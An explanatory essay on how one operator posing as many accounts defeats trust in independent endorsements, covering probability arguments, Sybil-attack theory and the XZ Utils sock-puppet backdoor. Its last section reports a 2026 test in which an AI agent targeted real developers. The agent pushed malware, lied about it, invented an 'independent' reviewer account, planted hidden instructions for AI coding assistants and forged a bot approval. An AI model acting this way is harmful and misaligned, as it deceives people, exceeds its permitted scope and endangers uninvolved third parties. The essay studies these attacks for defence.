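# Trust in independent endorsements when one AI agent can pose as many people

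## Why several independent endorsements are strong evidence, and how a Sybil attack undoes it

An endorsement is any signal from an account that counts in favour of something, such as an approval on a code change, a positive peer review, a star, a rating, or a supporting comment to a regulator. People and institutions rely on endorsements because they cannot examine everything themselves. A software project accepts a change once two or three people have approved it, a scientific conference accepts a paper on the advice of a few reviewers, and a shopper picks the kettle with four thousand good ratings. Agreement among several people is stronger evidence than one person's endorsement because separate people seldom make the same mistake.

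That reasoning fails if the people are not separate. Online, an institution sees accounts, each controlled by an operator, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent. One operator can run many accounts. A sock puppet is a false persona that supports or pressures someone while seeming to be an unconnected person, and people ran sock puppets long before language models could help them. AI agents are language models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as browsing, sending email and writing code. The question is how much easier they have made the practice.

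### Three approvals of a code change

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. Others review it before a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes, adds it to the project. If, for example, a reviewer approves good code 90% of the time and bad code 20% of the time, one approval is 4.5 times as likely when the code is good as when it is bad. This number is the approval's likelihood ratio.

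Suppose three reviewers check the code independently and all approve it. If the code is good, the probability of three approvals is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If it is bad, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 0.729/0.008, about 91. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 99% sure that the code is good, even though each reviewer approves a fifth of the bad code.

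The multiplication is valid only if the approvals are independent given the truth, meaning that once you know whether the code is good, learning one reviewer's verdict doesn't help you predict the others. Competent reviewers often agree because they are responding to the same code, and this doesn't weaken the evidence. The evidence is weaker when reviewers would still approve together even if the code were bad.

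Suppose the code is bad, and let s be the probability that its author controls all three accounts, in which case all three are certain to approve. With probability 1 − s the reviewers are real, and the probability that all three approve is still 0.008. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.729/(s + (1 − s) × 0.008).

| s | Likelihood ratio of three approvals | Highest possible ratio, 1/s | Probability that the code is good, from even odds |
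|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | no limit | 98.9% |
| 1% | 41 | 100 | 97.6% |
| 10% | 6.8 | 10 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 | 59% |

A one-in-a-hundred chance that three approvals come from a Sybil attack removes more than half of their weight as evidence. If the chance is one in ten, the three together are worth little more than one approval from a reviewer known to be real.

More approvals cannot raise the likelihood ratio above 1/s. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the bottom is at least s, because with probability s the endorsements were certain to come. Better reviewers do not help much either. If real reviewers approved only 2% of bad code instead of 20%, three honest approvals would have a likelihood ratio of about 91,000, but with s at 1%, the ratio would be 73.

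A single endorser who is certainly a separate person does help. Suppose s is 10%, but one of the three reviewers is known to be a real person unconnected with the author, so the author can fake only the other two. The ratio then rises from 6.8 to about 27, and the ceiling from 10 to 45, because the known reviewer's factor of 4.5 multiplies whatever the other two contribute.

The term s is the chance of false accounts among all bad changes. Most bad changes are honest mistakes, and people who make honest mistakes have no reason to invent reviewers. Among deliberately planted flaws, s could be close to 1. The same three approvals can therefore be good evidence against an honest mistake but almost no evidence against sabotage.

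Additional unanimous approvals can eventually weaken the evidence. With s at 1% in the example, the ratio rises to about 57 at five unanimous approvals, then falls to 35 at ten and 12 at twenty. Ten real reviewers would all approve a good change only about a third of the time, so ten approvals out of ten start to suggest one author with ten accounts. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but a badly run line-up leads witnesses to the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are bad and guilt starts at even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is bad, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses,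 and ten are weaker evidence than three.

A reply on a statistics blog at Columbia University, also titled *Too good to be true*, called most of the conclusions reasonable but questioned the claim that confidence eventually falls to that of a coin toss, and suggested that this claim depends on an assumption of independence. That seems right about the decline. Long unanimous runs are suspicious only if honest witnesses would sometimes disagree, and they disagree less when they share influences. The ceiling of 1/s is more robust because its derivation assumes nothing about how the honest endorsers relate to one another.

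### Honest people who share influences

Endorsements can lose their independence without any fraud. Suppose a devoted follower believes whatever a guru believes. The likelihood ratio for their two opinions together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second factor. That factor is the probability that the follower agrees given that the guru believes the claim and it is true, divided by the probability that the follower agrees given that the guru believes it and it is false. The devoted follower agrees either way, so the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who copies the guru 40% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. For the second opinion to add evidence, the second person must have some chance of noticing when the first is mistaken, for example by running their own experiment or reading the first person's reasons critically.

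Philosophers disagree about whether dependent opinions can add evidence. Alvin Goldman argued that they add nothing, so a novice choosing between rival experts should not simply "go by the numbers". Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's general principle is false and that his formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. An exception seems possible when followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because the size of a following is then some evidence about the leader. That exception does not cover sock puppets, because a fake account does not choose its operator.

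The mathematical debate concerns the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is more often right than wrong, and the votes are independent given the truth, the chance that the majority is right grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, examined how people's opinions must be caused for their votes to be independent in this sense. The votes are independent if the truth is the only influence that voters share and voters do not influence each other, which is rare. If sunshine makes every juror more lenient, one juror's vote of "innocent" makes the same vote from another juror more likely, even when all the defendants are guilty.

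Shared evidence weakens endorsements in the same way. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in courtrooms, and in many expert panels, the jurors all respond to one body of evidence rather than to the facts directly. Code reviewers are in much the same position, because they all read the same code, test results and author's description, so a misleading description misleads all of them.

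To fix this, Dietrich and Spiekermann require judgments to be independent only once both the truth and all the shared influences are given. Those influences make each person more likely to be right than wrong on easy problems, but mislead people on hard ones. For example, if a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that gives a rare false negative, each doctor will probably get the answer wrong, however carefully they think. Assuming that everyone is equally competent, and that hard problems mislead people exactly as much as easy ones help them, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy problems as the group grows. If 95% of problems are easy, even a vast crowd is right no more than 95% of the time. The result is somewhat fragile, because without the symmetry between easy and hard problems a larger crowd can do worse than a smaller one. In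 a companion paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) sum up the more general lesson as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

Some correlation is tolerable. The political economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem's limit survives if the average covariance between voters is small enough. But correlations that look modest turn out to be expensive, as a formula from the study of forecasting makes plain. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, their combined opinion is worth as much as that of

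n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. The derivation is short. Average n estimates whose errors have equal variance and the same correlation r between every pair, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. Independent estimates would need only the number above to do as well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *LIMITS FOR THE PRECISION AND VALUE OF INFORMATION FROM DEPENDENT SOURCES*, who analysed the case of normally distributed errors, called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". With r at 0.3, ten people are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. The limit is 1/r, so even a million would not be worth three and a half.

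Human experts' judgments are often more strongly correlated than that. Broomell and Budescu, in *WHY ARE EXPERTS CORRELATED?*, collect correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling, and trace this agreement largely to overlap in the information experts use. But these figures describe the judgments themselves, and good judges agree partly because they are right, so putting the figures straight into the formula will undercount the experts.

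The cleanest recent measurements of correlation between errors themselves come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven model families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was taken to be the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was about as accurate as the best single model (72.0% against 71.8%). The errors were correlated even though nobody was cheating and the models came from competing companies.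 Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind today's best, but larger panels show the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges labeling data for online shopping were worth about 2.6 independent ones, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was worth about two.

One limit of the formula that matters particularly for false accounts is that an average correlation hides clusters. *SynthAVE* found an average correlation of 0.36 between judges' errors, but the figure was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. (Kohli found hardly any such gap, so choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee different opinions.) Suppose ten accounts endorse something, five of them belong to one person, and the other five belong to five unconnected people. Ten of the 45 pairs are perfectly correlated,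 so the average correlation r is 0.22 and the formula gives 3.3 effective opinions. That is correct for someone who gives all ten accounts equal weight, but someone who could spot the cluster and count it once would have six.

The effective number also depends on which error one measures. The same 32 judges were worth about two votes on right-or-wrong errors, but between 2.3 and 3.8 when the task was to match the spread of human opinion. The effective number describes the precision of an average and is not an exponent, so raising the reviewer's 4.5 to the power 2.2 does not give a likelihood ratio. Kohli adds that correlations from classification tasks may not carry over to code review.

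The most serious limit is that r comes from past behaviour. An operator with ten accounts can have them disagree on a hundred trivial questions and agree on the one that matters, so the measured correlation would stay low until the attack. Against a deliberate adversary the relevant quantity is s, which cannot be measured directly from any amount of past agreement or disagreement.

### The Sybil attack and Douceur's results

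In a Sybil attack, one operator presents itself to a system as many separate participants. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named it after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities, and showed how hard it is to prevent. The paper was about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store copies of each other's files. Three copies on three machines are safe if one machine fails, but if the three machines are really one machine under three names, a single failure destroys every copy. This is the same problem as with the three reviewers.

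Douceur separates entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present. A newcomer's machine knows the others only through messages. The model favors the defenders by assuming that messages always arrive and that strong cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. Cryptography can show that the same party is behind a name today as yesterday, but not that two names belong to two different parties. To check that, a participant can ask a trusted authority, test the newcomers directly, or rely on the word of others it has already accepted.

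Without an authority, two parties can prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. In a direct test, the tester therefore gives each identity a task that uses up a scarce resource. The tester may demand a quick reply, which strains the identity's connection. It may send a large block of random data to store and later ask for excerpts. Or it may set a computational puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but is quick to check.

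Such tests limit the number of false identities but do not rule them out, because participants have unequal resources. The tester has to make the task easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with fifty times that machine's resources can do the task fifty times and present fifty identities. The damage is proportional to the attacker's resources, and a large open system will always contain some participants with far more resources than the weakest.

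The tests must also be simultaneous. If the tester examines newcomers one at a time, an attacker can pass as the first, free the resources, and reuse them to pass as any number of others. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for excerpts, which forces every identity to hold its data indefinitely. But an effective storage test must fill most of a participant's disk, leaving little space for anything useful.

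It is natural to hope that accepted members could do the checking by vouching, that is, by taking responsibility for admitting newcomers. Say a newcomer needs three vouchers. Three attackers who get in honestly, one identity each, can then vouch for any number of invented newcomers, who can vouch for more. A lone attacker with the resources of four ordinary machines can do it too, by first passing the direct tests under several names. Once the false identities reach the required number of vouchers, the rule stops nothing. (Later designs try to limit the damage by looking at who is connected to whom.)

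Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if members do their checking at different times. On Monday, it uses all its resources to pass three members' test under one identity. On Tuesday, it does the same under another identity with three other members. Three members have then tested each identity and sincerely endorsed it. If each identity needs three endorsements and there are 300 honest members, a single machine with minimal resources can obtain 100 identities. A network built to survive when a third of its identities are hostile could then fail with only one hostile participant in 300.

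So a system without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone checks everyone else at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur's short proofs show how little an attacker needs, and he concludes that in a large system these conditions are unreasonable to assume and impractical to create.

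A central authority can protect against a Sybil attack by linking each identity to one entity through means outside the network. Some systems rely openly on such an authority, such as a certification company, but the reliance can also be hidden. For example, a system that treats each internet address as a separate participant depends on the bodies that allot addresses. Douceur warned that if those bodies changed how they allot addresses for unrelated reasons, the protection could disappear without anyone noticing.

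An authority does not remove the difficulty, however. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and costly, and also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities. *On the establishment of distinct identities in overlay networks* describes an alternative to such an authority, in which certificates establish where a machine is and identities in different places are treated as distinct. These certificates work even when some of the certifiers are corrupt. However, they distinguish only machines, while independent endorsements have to come from different operators, and one operator could rent servers in twenty cities.

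### What false voices used to cost

Most institutions that rely on endorsements have had an informal resource test, because pretending to be many people is hard work, but have never run one in Douceur's sense. Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, on the claim that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". People have about the same amount of time and energy as each other, so they came closer to Douceur's condition of equal resources than computers ever did. An organisation could create more personas by hiring more people, but it had to pay each of them.

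Opening the accounts is the smallest of the costs. Each account may require an email address, a phone number, a payment card or a solved puzzle meant to stop automated programs. An AI agent can plausibly fill in the forms, but it still has to get the phone numbers, which are not obviously cheaper for an AI agent than for a person.

A person who invents twenty reviewers has to give each one a distinct voice, with its own habits, interests and mistakes, and tends to slip back into a single voice. This seems to be the part of a Sybil attack that language models are most likely to make easier, since they can write in whatever manner they are given. But Kohli cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, so twenty personas from one model may resemble each other in ways that a patient reader or another program could detect.

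Fake endorsers also need convincing account histories. Most communities give little weight to an account created yesterday, and building a credible past takes months of small, useful, boring contributions. An agent can plausibly make those contributions. It cannot make an account two years old in a week, but an operator can age a hundred accounts over the same two years, because they can all age at the same time. Requiring old accounts was a good test as long as each account also needed a person's attention during those years.

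Relationships take more demanding attention, because someone has to answer messages, remember past conversations, do favours and be pleasant to people who are tired or suspicious. An agent that can send email and keep notes might maintain dozens of such relationships at once. It is much less certain that it can earn enough trust for a maintainer to hand over control, and a video call or a meeting at a conference may expose the deception.

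The last group of checks uses documents and bodies, such as a passport, a live photograph or an iris scan. These look like the hardest checks for AI to make cheaper to pass, since an AI agent has no passport or iris. Forged images may get past a careless remote check. If the check is sound, an operator who wants a hundred identities must find a hundred people willing to lend theirs and pay what they charge.

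## XZ Utils: invented users who pressed a maintainer to share control

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed its file format between 2005 and 2008, and it spread through Linux, the family of operating systems that runs most servers. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, use it. Yet in 2021 Collin was maintaining XZ Utils alone, unpaid and in his spare time. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which reconstructs the case from the project's code history and mailing list, describes a quiet project with about ten active people in its chat channel.

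The tools attracted an attacker because of an obscure connection to SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified the SSH server to report when it had started. The modification loaded a system library, which loaded XZ's compression library. Code hidden in XZ's library could therefore run inside the SSH server, which decides who may log in.

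Between October 2021 and March 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan became XZ's second maintainer and planted malicious code in it. In the spring and summer of 2022, other accounts, apparently sock puppets, pressed Collin, the existing maintainer, to share control. This was before the release of ChatGPT, so the case is a fair record of what such an operation required before capable AI agents.

### Complaints, and a successor already at hand

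Russ Cox assembled the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, a harmless file of editor settings. More harmless patches followed, and by late April 2022 Collin had accepted four of them. Then "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that another of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted.

On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and "might have a bigger role in the future". On 7 June Kumar joined the discussion and said that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the current one "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid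 hobby project.

Ens replied on 21 June. He briefly expressed sympathy, then told Collin that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over either the main version or the Java one. The next day Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" (Committing a change records it in the project's code.) A week later Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

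The complaints worked partly because they were true. Collin could see that patches were waiting, but he couldn't see how many people minded. If one operator wrote both sets of messages, their agreement gave him no evidence of how many did. The mailing list was also small, so two complainants carried more weight. Przymus and Durieux count 29 previously active users and eight newcomers in this period, six of whom were active at no other time.

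Cox writes in his timeline that the pressure worked, but it may only have hastened a handover that Collin was already considering. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and by then Jia Tan had done months of useful work.

### From co-maintainer to backdoor

By the end of November 2022, the project's documentation listed Jia Tan as a maintainer, and a month later Jia Tan was adding changes directly. In June 2023 a new persona, "Hans Jansen", contributed a small speed improvement, which Collin accepted. The backdoor later used that change as its entry point.

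Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained an improved backdoor. On an affected server, anyone with a particular secret key could run any command without logging in.

The backdoor was useless until the big Linux distributions adopted the new version, so a second round of persuasion began. Jia Tan emailed Richard Jones of Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to take version 5.6.1, and two more unknown accounts supported the request the next day. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reproduces their messages. Both accounts said they had run into errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults, and welcomed the new version as a fix. The backdoor in 5.6.0 had caused those errors. When a Debian developer objected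 to updating the package in this way, one of the accounts replied, "can this just be fixed?" Debian adopted 5.6.1 on 27 March.

### What the operation took

Whoever ran the accounts put most of their work into Jia Tan. Securelist counts more than 500 patches by that account across several projects. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up the largest part of Jia Tan's contributions to XZ, and that only eight commits were malicious. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and announced releases.

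The invented users took almost no effort to run. In 2022 Kumar sent six short complaints and Ens sent two messages. Neither account had any real history, and nobody seems to have looked for one. AI agents would therefore save an operator little effort on the complaints but a great deal on the two years of patient, useful work. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make such attacks easier, because language models can generate believable contributions. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that the changes earn a person no credibility. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that an AI agent had already used a sock puppet to back its own code during testing.

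### Who ran the accounts

The messages, the code and their dates are public, but it is a well-supported inference that one operator ran the accounts. Jones wrote on the day the news broke that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were "almost certainly not real peoples' names". The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the accounts using Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days before.

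These clues are not independent. A real user who wanted privacy might open a new address just to write to a mailing list, and would then have both a new key and no history. An old Proton Mail account can also have a new key. The Intercept quotes a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who thought the accounts fit a familiar pattern of sock puppets but acknowledged that it could all be coincidence. Przymus and Durieux found similar patterns of activity among the accounts but no direct links between them.

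Securelist sets out three possibilities. A small team may have run everything, one person may have, or Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, Kumar and Ens may have been real users who happened to complain. The malicious commits fell outside Jia Tan's usual working hours, which is some evidence that someone else made them, although a rushed schedule would also explain it. The third possibility does not easily account for Hans Jansen, who in June 2023 supplied a piece that the backdoor needed, disappeared, and returned nine months later to promote the result. Whether a team or one person ran everything makes no difference to the value of the endorsements, because a team working together is still a single operator.

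Nobody has publicly identified that operator. CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community* reports that many security experts suspect a state because of the operation's patience and skill. Attempts to locate Jia Tan from commit times have produced conflicting answers. One pair of researchers favoured Eastern Europe. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, ignored the declared time zones, which are easy to fake, and found that about 85% of the commits were made between noon and 5 p.m. Greenwich time. Those hours are 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in the time zone Jia Tan claimed, which covers China and Singapore. Bachmeyer thought the pattern looked like office hours somewhere else, but called the analysis unfinished and the pattern a weak indicator.

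### Slow logins, and an archive that differed from the code

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor, which none of the project's reviewers had caught. He had noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test machines were using too much processing power, and he remembered some odd Valgrind errors. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. He traced the delay to XZ's library and at first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found the same code in the files that the project itself had published.

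Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public the next day. The bad versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The discovery owed a lot to luck. The attacker had also nearly run out of time, because on 5 March the developers of the system library that connected SSH to XZ had accepted a change that would have broken the connection.

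Reviewers had little chance of spotting the backdoor because the attacker had split it in two. The larger part was in the project's public repository, where contributors read and discuss the code. It was disguised as two compressed test files, one labelled damaged and the other good. A compression project needs such files, and people can't read them the way they read code. The smaller part, the trigger that unpacked the hidden code, was in the release archive, the set of files a maintainer publishes with each new version. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed the two backdoored archives and that the trigger was never in the repository.

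Archives normally differ from the repository because maintainers add manual pages and ready-made set-up scripts so that others can build the software with fewer tools. Many distributions build from the archive for that reason. The trigger was a few extra lines in one such script. The signature on the archive was genuine, but it proved only that Jia Tan had made the archive.

### Reproducible builds

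Building software means turning its source code into a program that a computer can run. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A stranger can then check a maintainer's claim that a program was built from the published source code by rebuilding it and comparing the files. The result doesn't depend on how many accounts vouch for the maintainer or how long the maintainer has been around.

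The method could have exposed the XZ attack in two ways. If maintainers make the archive itself reproducible, as the PostgreSQL project does, anyone can regenerate it from the repository and find an unexplained extra line by comparing the two copies. Without the maintainers' help, anyone can still build the program from the archive and again from the repository, then compare the results. Harmless additions such as manual pages don't change the program, so a difference means something in the archive has altered it.

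*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) tested whether the backdoor could be found by building XZ from both the release archive and the source repository and comparing the results. Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, found that the two builds matched for both a clean version of XZ and the backdoored one, because the backdoor's trigger worked only while someone was building a package for Debian, Fedora or a similar system. After Malka changed one setting to imitate such a system, the library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function that the other lacked. The comparison therefore works if someone runs it in the conditions the attacker is targeting. Package builds on Debian and Fedora would have set off the trigger, but ordinary NixOS builds would not have.

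Neither comparison can find malicious code that is in the repository, because that code goes into both builds. In late February 2024, Jia Tan slipped a tiny typo into the XZ repository that disabled the use of Landlock, a Linux security feature. Collin, who is listed as its committer, missed it. If everyone had been checking archives, the attacker would have had to put the trigger in the repository too. Someone might have read it there, but the Landlock typo suggests that they might also have missed it. Malka adds that the comparison tools must also be trustworthy, since a corrupted one could in theory make two different builds look alike.

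According to *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), a year after the attack there was still no known effort to routinely check that well-known projects' archives matched their repositories. A new project had done this for five packages, but the developer who ran it had prepared all five with this check in mind. He then tried the current XZ archive and gave up because he could not recreate the set of tools its maintainer had used.

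### Approaches to other projects

In April 2024 two organisations that support open-source software warned that XZ might not be an isolated case. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, Ginn and Arasaratnam reported that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The emails urged it to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities, and asked it to make the sender a maintainer despite little previous involvement. The foundation gave nobody access. Its staff saw a similar pattern in two popular projects hosted elsewhere and alerted both projects and the US government.

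This is weaker evidence than the XZ record. The alert doesn't name the projects or the senders, and since nobody gained access, there was no malicious code to confirm the motive. An impatient or self-important volunteer might send such emails too. Still, it would be a strange coincidence for several unrelated people to send the same message from accounts with overlapping details. The alert lists endorsements from other unknown community members as one of its warning signs. It also recommends vetting maintainers periodically, for instance by asking whether anyone has met them.

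On 31 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, by taking over an account that people already trusted. This was a shorter route than inventing impatient users and earning a promotion, and it took about two weeks from first contact to release. The attacker had drawn the lead maintainer into a fake online meeting, where an error message prompted him to install an update that was really malware. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) linked the attack to a North Korean group. SecurityWeek reported that the same group then tried similar tricks on several other maintainers, whose packages together have billions of downloads.

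## The 2026 UK test in which an AI agent endorsed its own code

As far as anyone knows, people ran the accounts that pressed XZ's maintainer. In July 2026 an AI agent did something similar without being told to. It proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and, when a stranger objected, used a second account to vouch for the code. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that the AI company Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the agent's hacking ability at the time.

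The case is unusually well documented because AISI had a log of the agent's actions and written reasoning, which showed which accounts it ran. Investigators of the XZ attack could only infer that one operator was behind several names.

### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks that an AI agent tries to break into. In each run, an agent worked alone over many steps to solve a challenge such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July.

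The agents ran on machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 actions in nine runs, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but The Hacker News warns against using these figures to compare the models, because AISI has not shown that they worked under the same conditions. The ten runs are also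 not independent of each other, since some agents used accounts that agents in other runs had left behind. Most of the 19 actions trace back to a single agent.

### A pull request and its invented reviewer

The agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. AISI described it in a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, written for the security company Socket, recounts the run. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the report's main diagram, which quotes the agent's comments.

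The agent first searched the internet for words related to the range's fictional setting. Chance matches led it to two software developers and a public project one of them maintained. It concluded that a computer inside the range would automatically install the project's next release, so malicious code in that release would give it access to the simulated network. This is called a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its target through software the target installs. The agent's reasoning was wrong at every step, and neither developer had any connection with AISI.

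The agent then looked up both developers' email addresses and past activity, and estimated when the maintainer would be online. It registered accounts under false names on GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub's sign-up checks stopped its early attempts but not the later ones. The agent used one account, called the author account here, to open a pull request that fixed a real bug and also contained hidden malicious code. It wrote from this account that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge into the project.

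A GitHub user unconnected to the agent then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The author account replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another of the agent's replies, "I don't think your warning is fair."

Next the agent used another GitHub account, the reviewer account, to pose as a user of the software. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's diagram, it planned to post the reviewer's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent wrote from the reviewer account, "I reviewed the code myself," and said it could see no malware. It then used the author account to thank the reviewer for the "independent verification".

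The agent was therefore deliberately making the review look independent. It gave the reviewer a different role from the author's and left a gap between the comments. Readers might check both when judging whether two people are connected. The agent also used the thank-you note to present the reviewer as independent.

The agent also wrote privately to both developers under invented names. Gooding reports how many file transfers it sent this way, but not how many senders it invented.

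| False identity | What the agent did with it |
|---|---|
| Author account on GitHub | Opened the pull request, declared it ready, denied that it was malicious, and thanked the reviewer account |
| Reviewer account on GitHub | Claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong |
| Invented senders | Emailed both developers and sent five file transfers, two carrying malicious code and three urging the maintainer to merge and release the change |
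| Invented bot | Left a message for the next AI agent to read, stating that the pull request was approved and awaiting merge |

AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the file transfers. The bot's message differs from the other forgeries because it reported an approval that had never happened, whereas the reviewer account did give an approval, though a worthless one. A person could quickly check this on the project's page, but a coding assistant that takes the discussion at face value might not.

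### Why the attack failed

The stranger had noticed malicious instructions in a bug report connected with the pull request. The agent had aimed them at AI coding assistants and hidden them in text that the normal page did not display. The stranger then ran the code inside a container, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer, and warned the maintainer. The agent could briefly run commands inside the container, but it did not get out or obtain any passwords. Running the code directly on an ordinary computer could have caused much more harm.

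The agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after someone challenged it. It edited its earlier posts, rewrote the record of its changes, and falsely described the malware as an accidental leftover from development. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent also considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request after concluding that it contained malware.

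Counting approvals would not have helped. Of the accounts quoted in AISI's diagram, two supported the code and one opposed it. The imaginary reviewers from the earlier example reject 10% of good code and 80% of bad code, so an honest rejection is eight times as likely if the code is bad. An approval from them is 4.5 times as likely if the code is good, so treating the reviewer account's approval as genuine would have reduced the evidence against the code from 8 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. Counting the author account's self-review as another approval would have changed that to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the code. The agent could have increased this ratio by adding more accounts.

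The stranger's warning deserved more weight than one vote because it pointed to particular code and a repeatable test, so anyone could check it. The reviewer account offered no evidence. Being able to check the warning mattered because the maintainer did not know the stranger either, and a malicious operator could just as easily use false accounts to denounce good code.

The accounts' age was another clue. The agent had created both during the run, so neither could have been more than a day and a half old. A patient operator can remove this clue by letting the accounts age before using them.

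The outcome is not very reassuring. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agent may also have drawn suspicion by trying too many things at once. Without the instructions hidden in the bug report, the stranger might have had no reason to look at the code.

### Several agents behind one account

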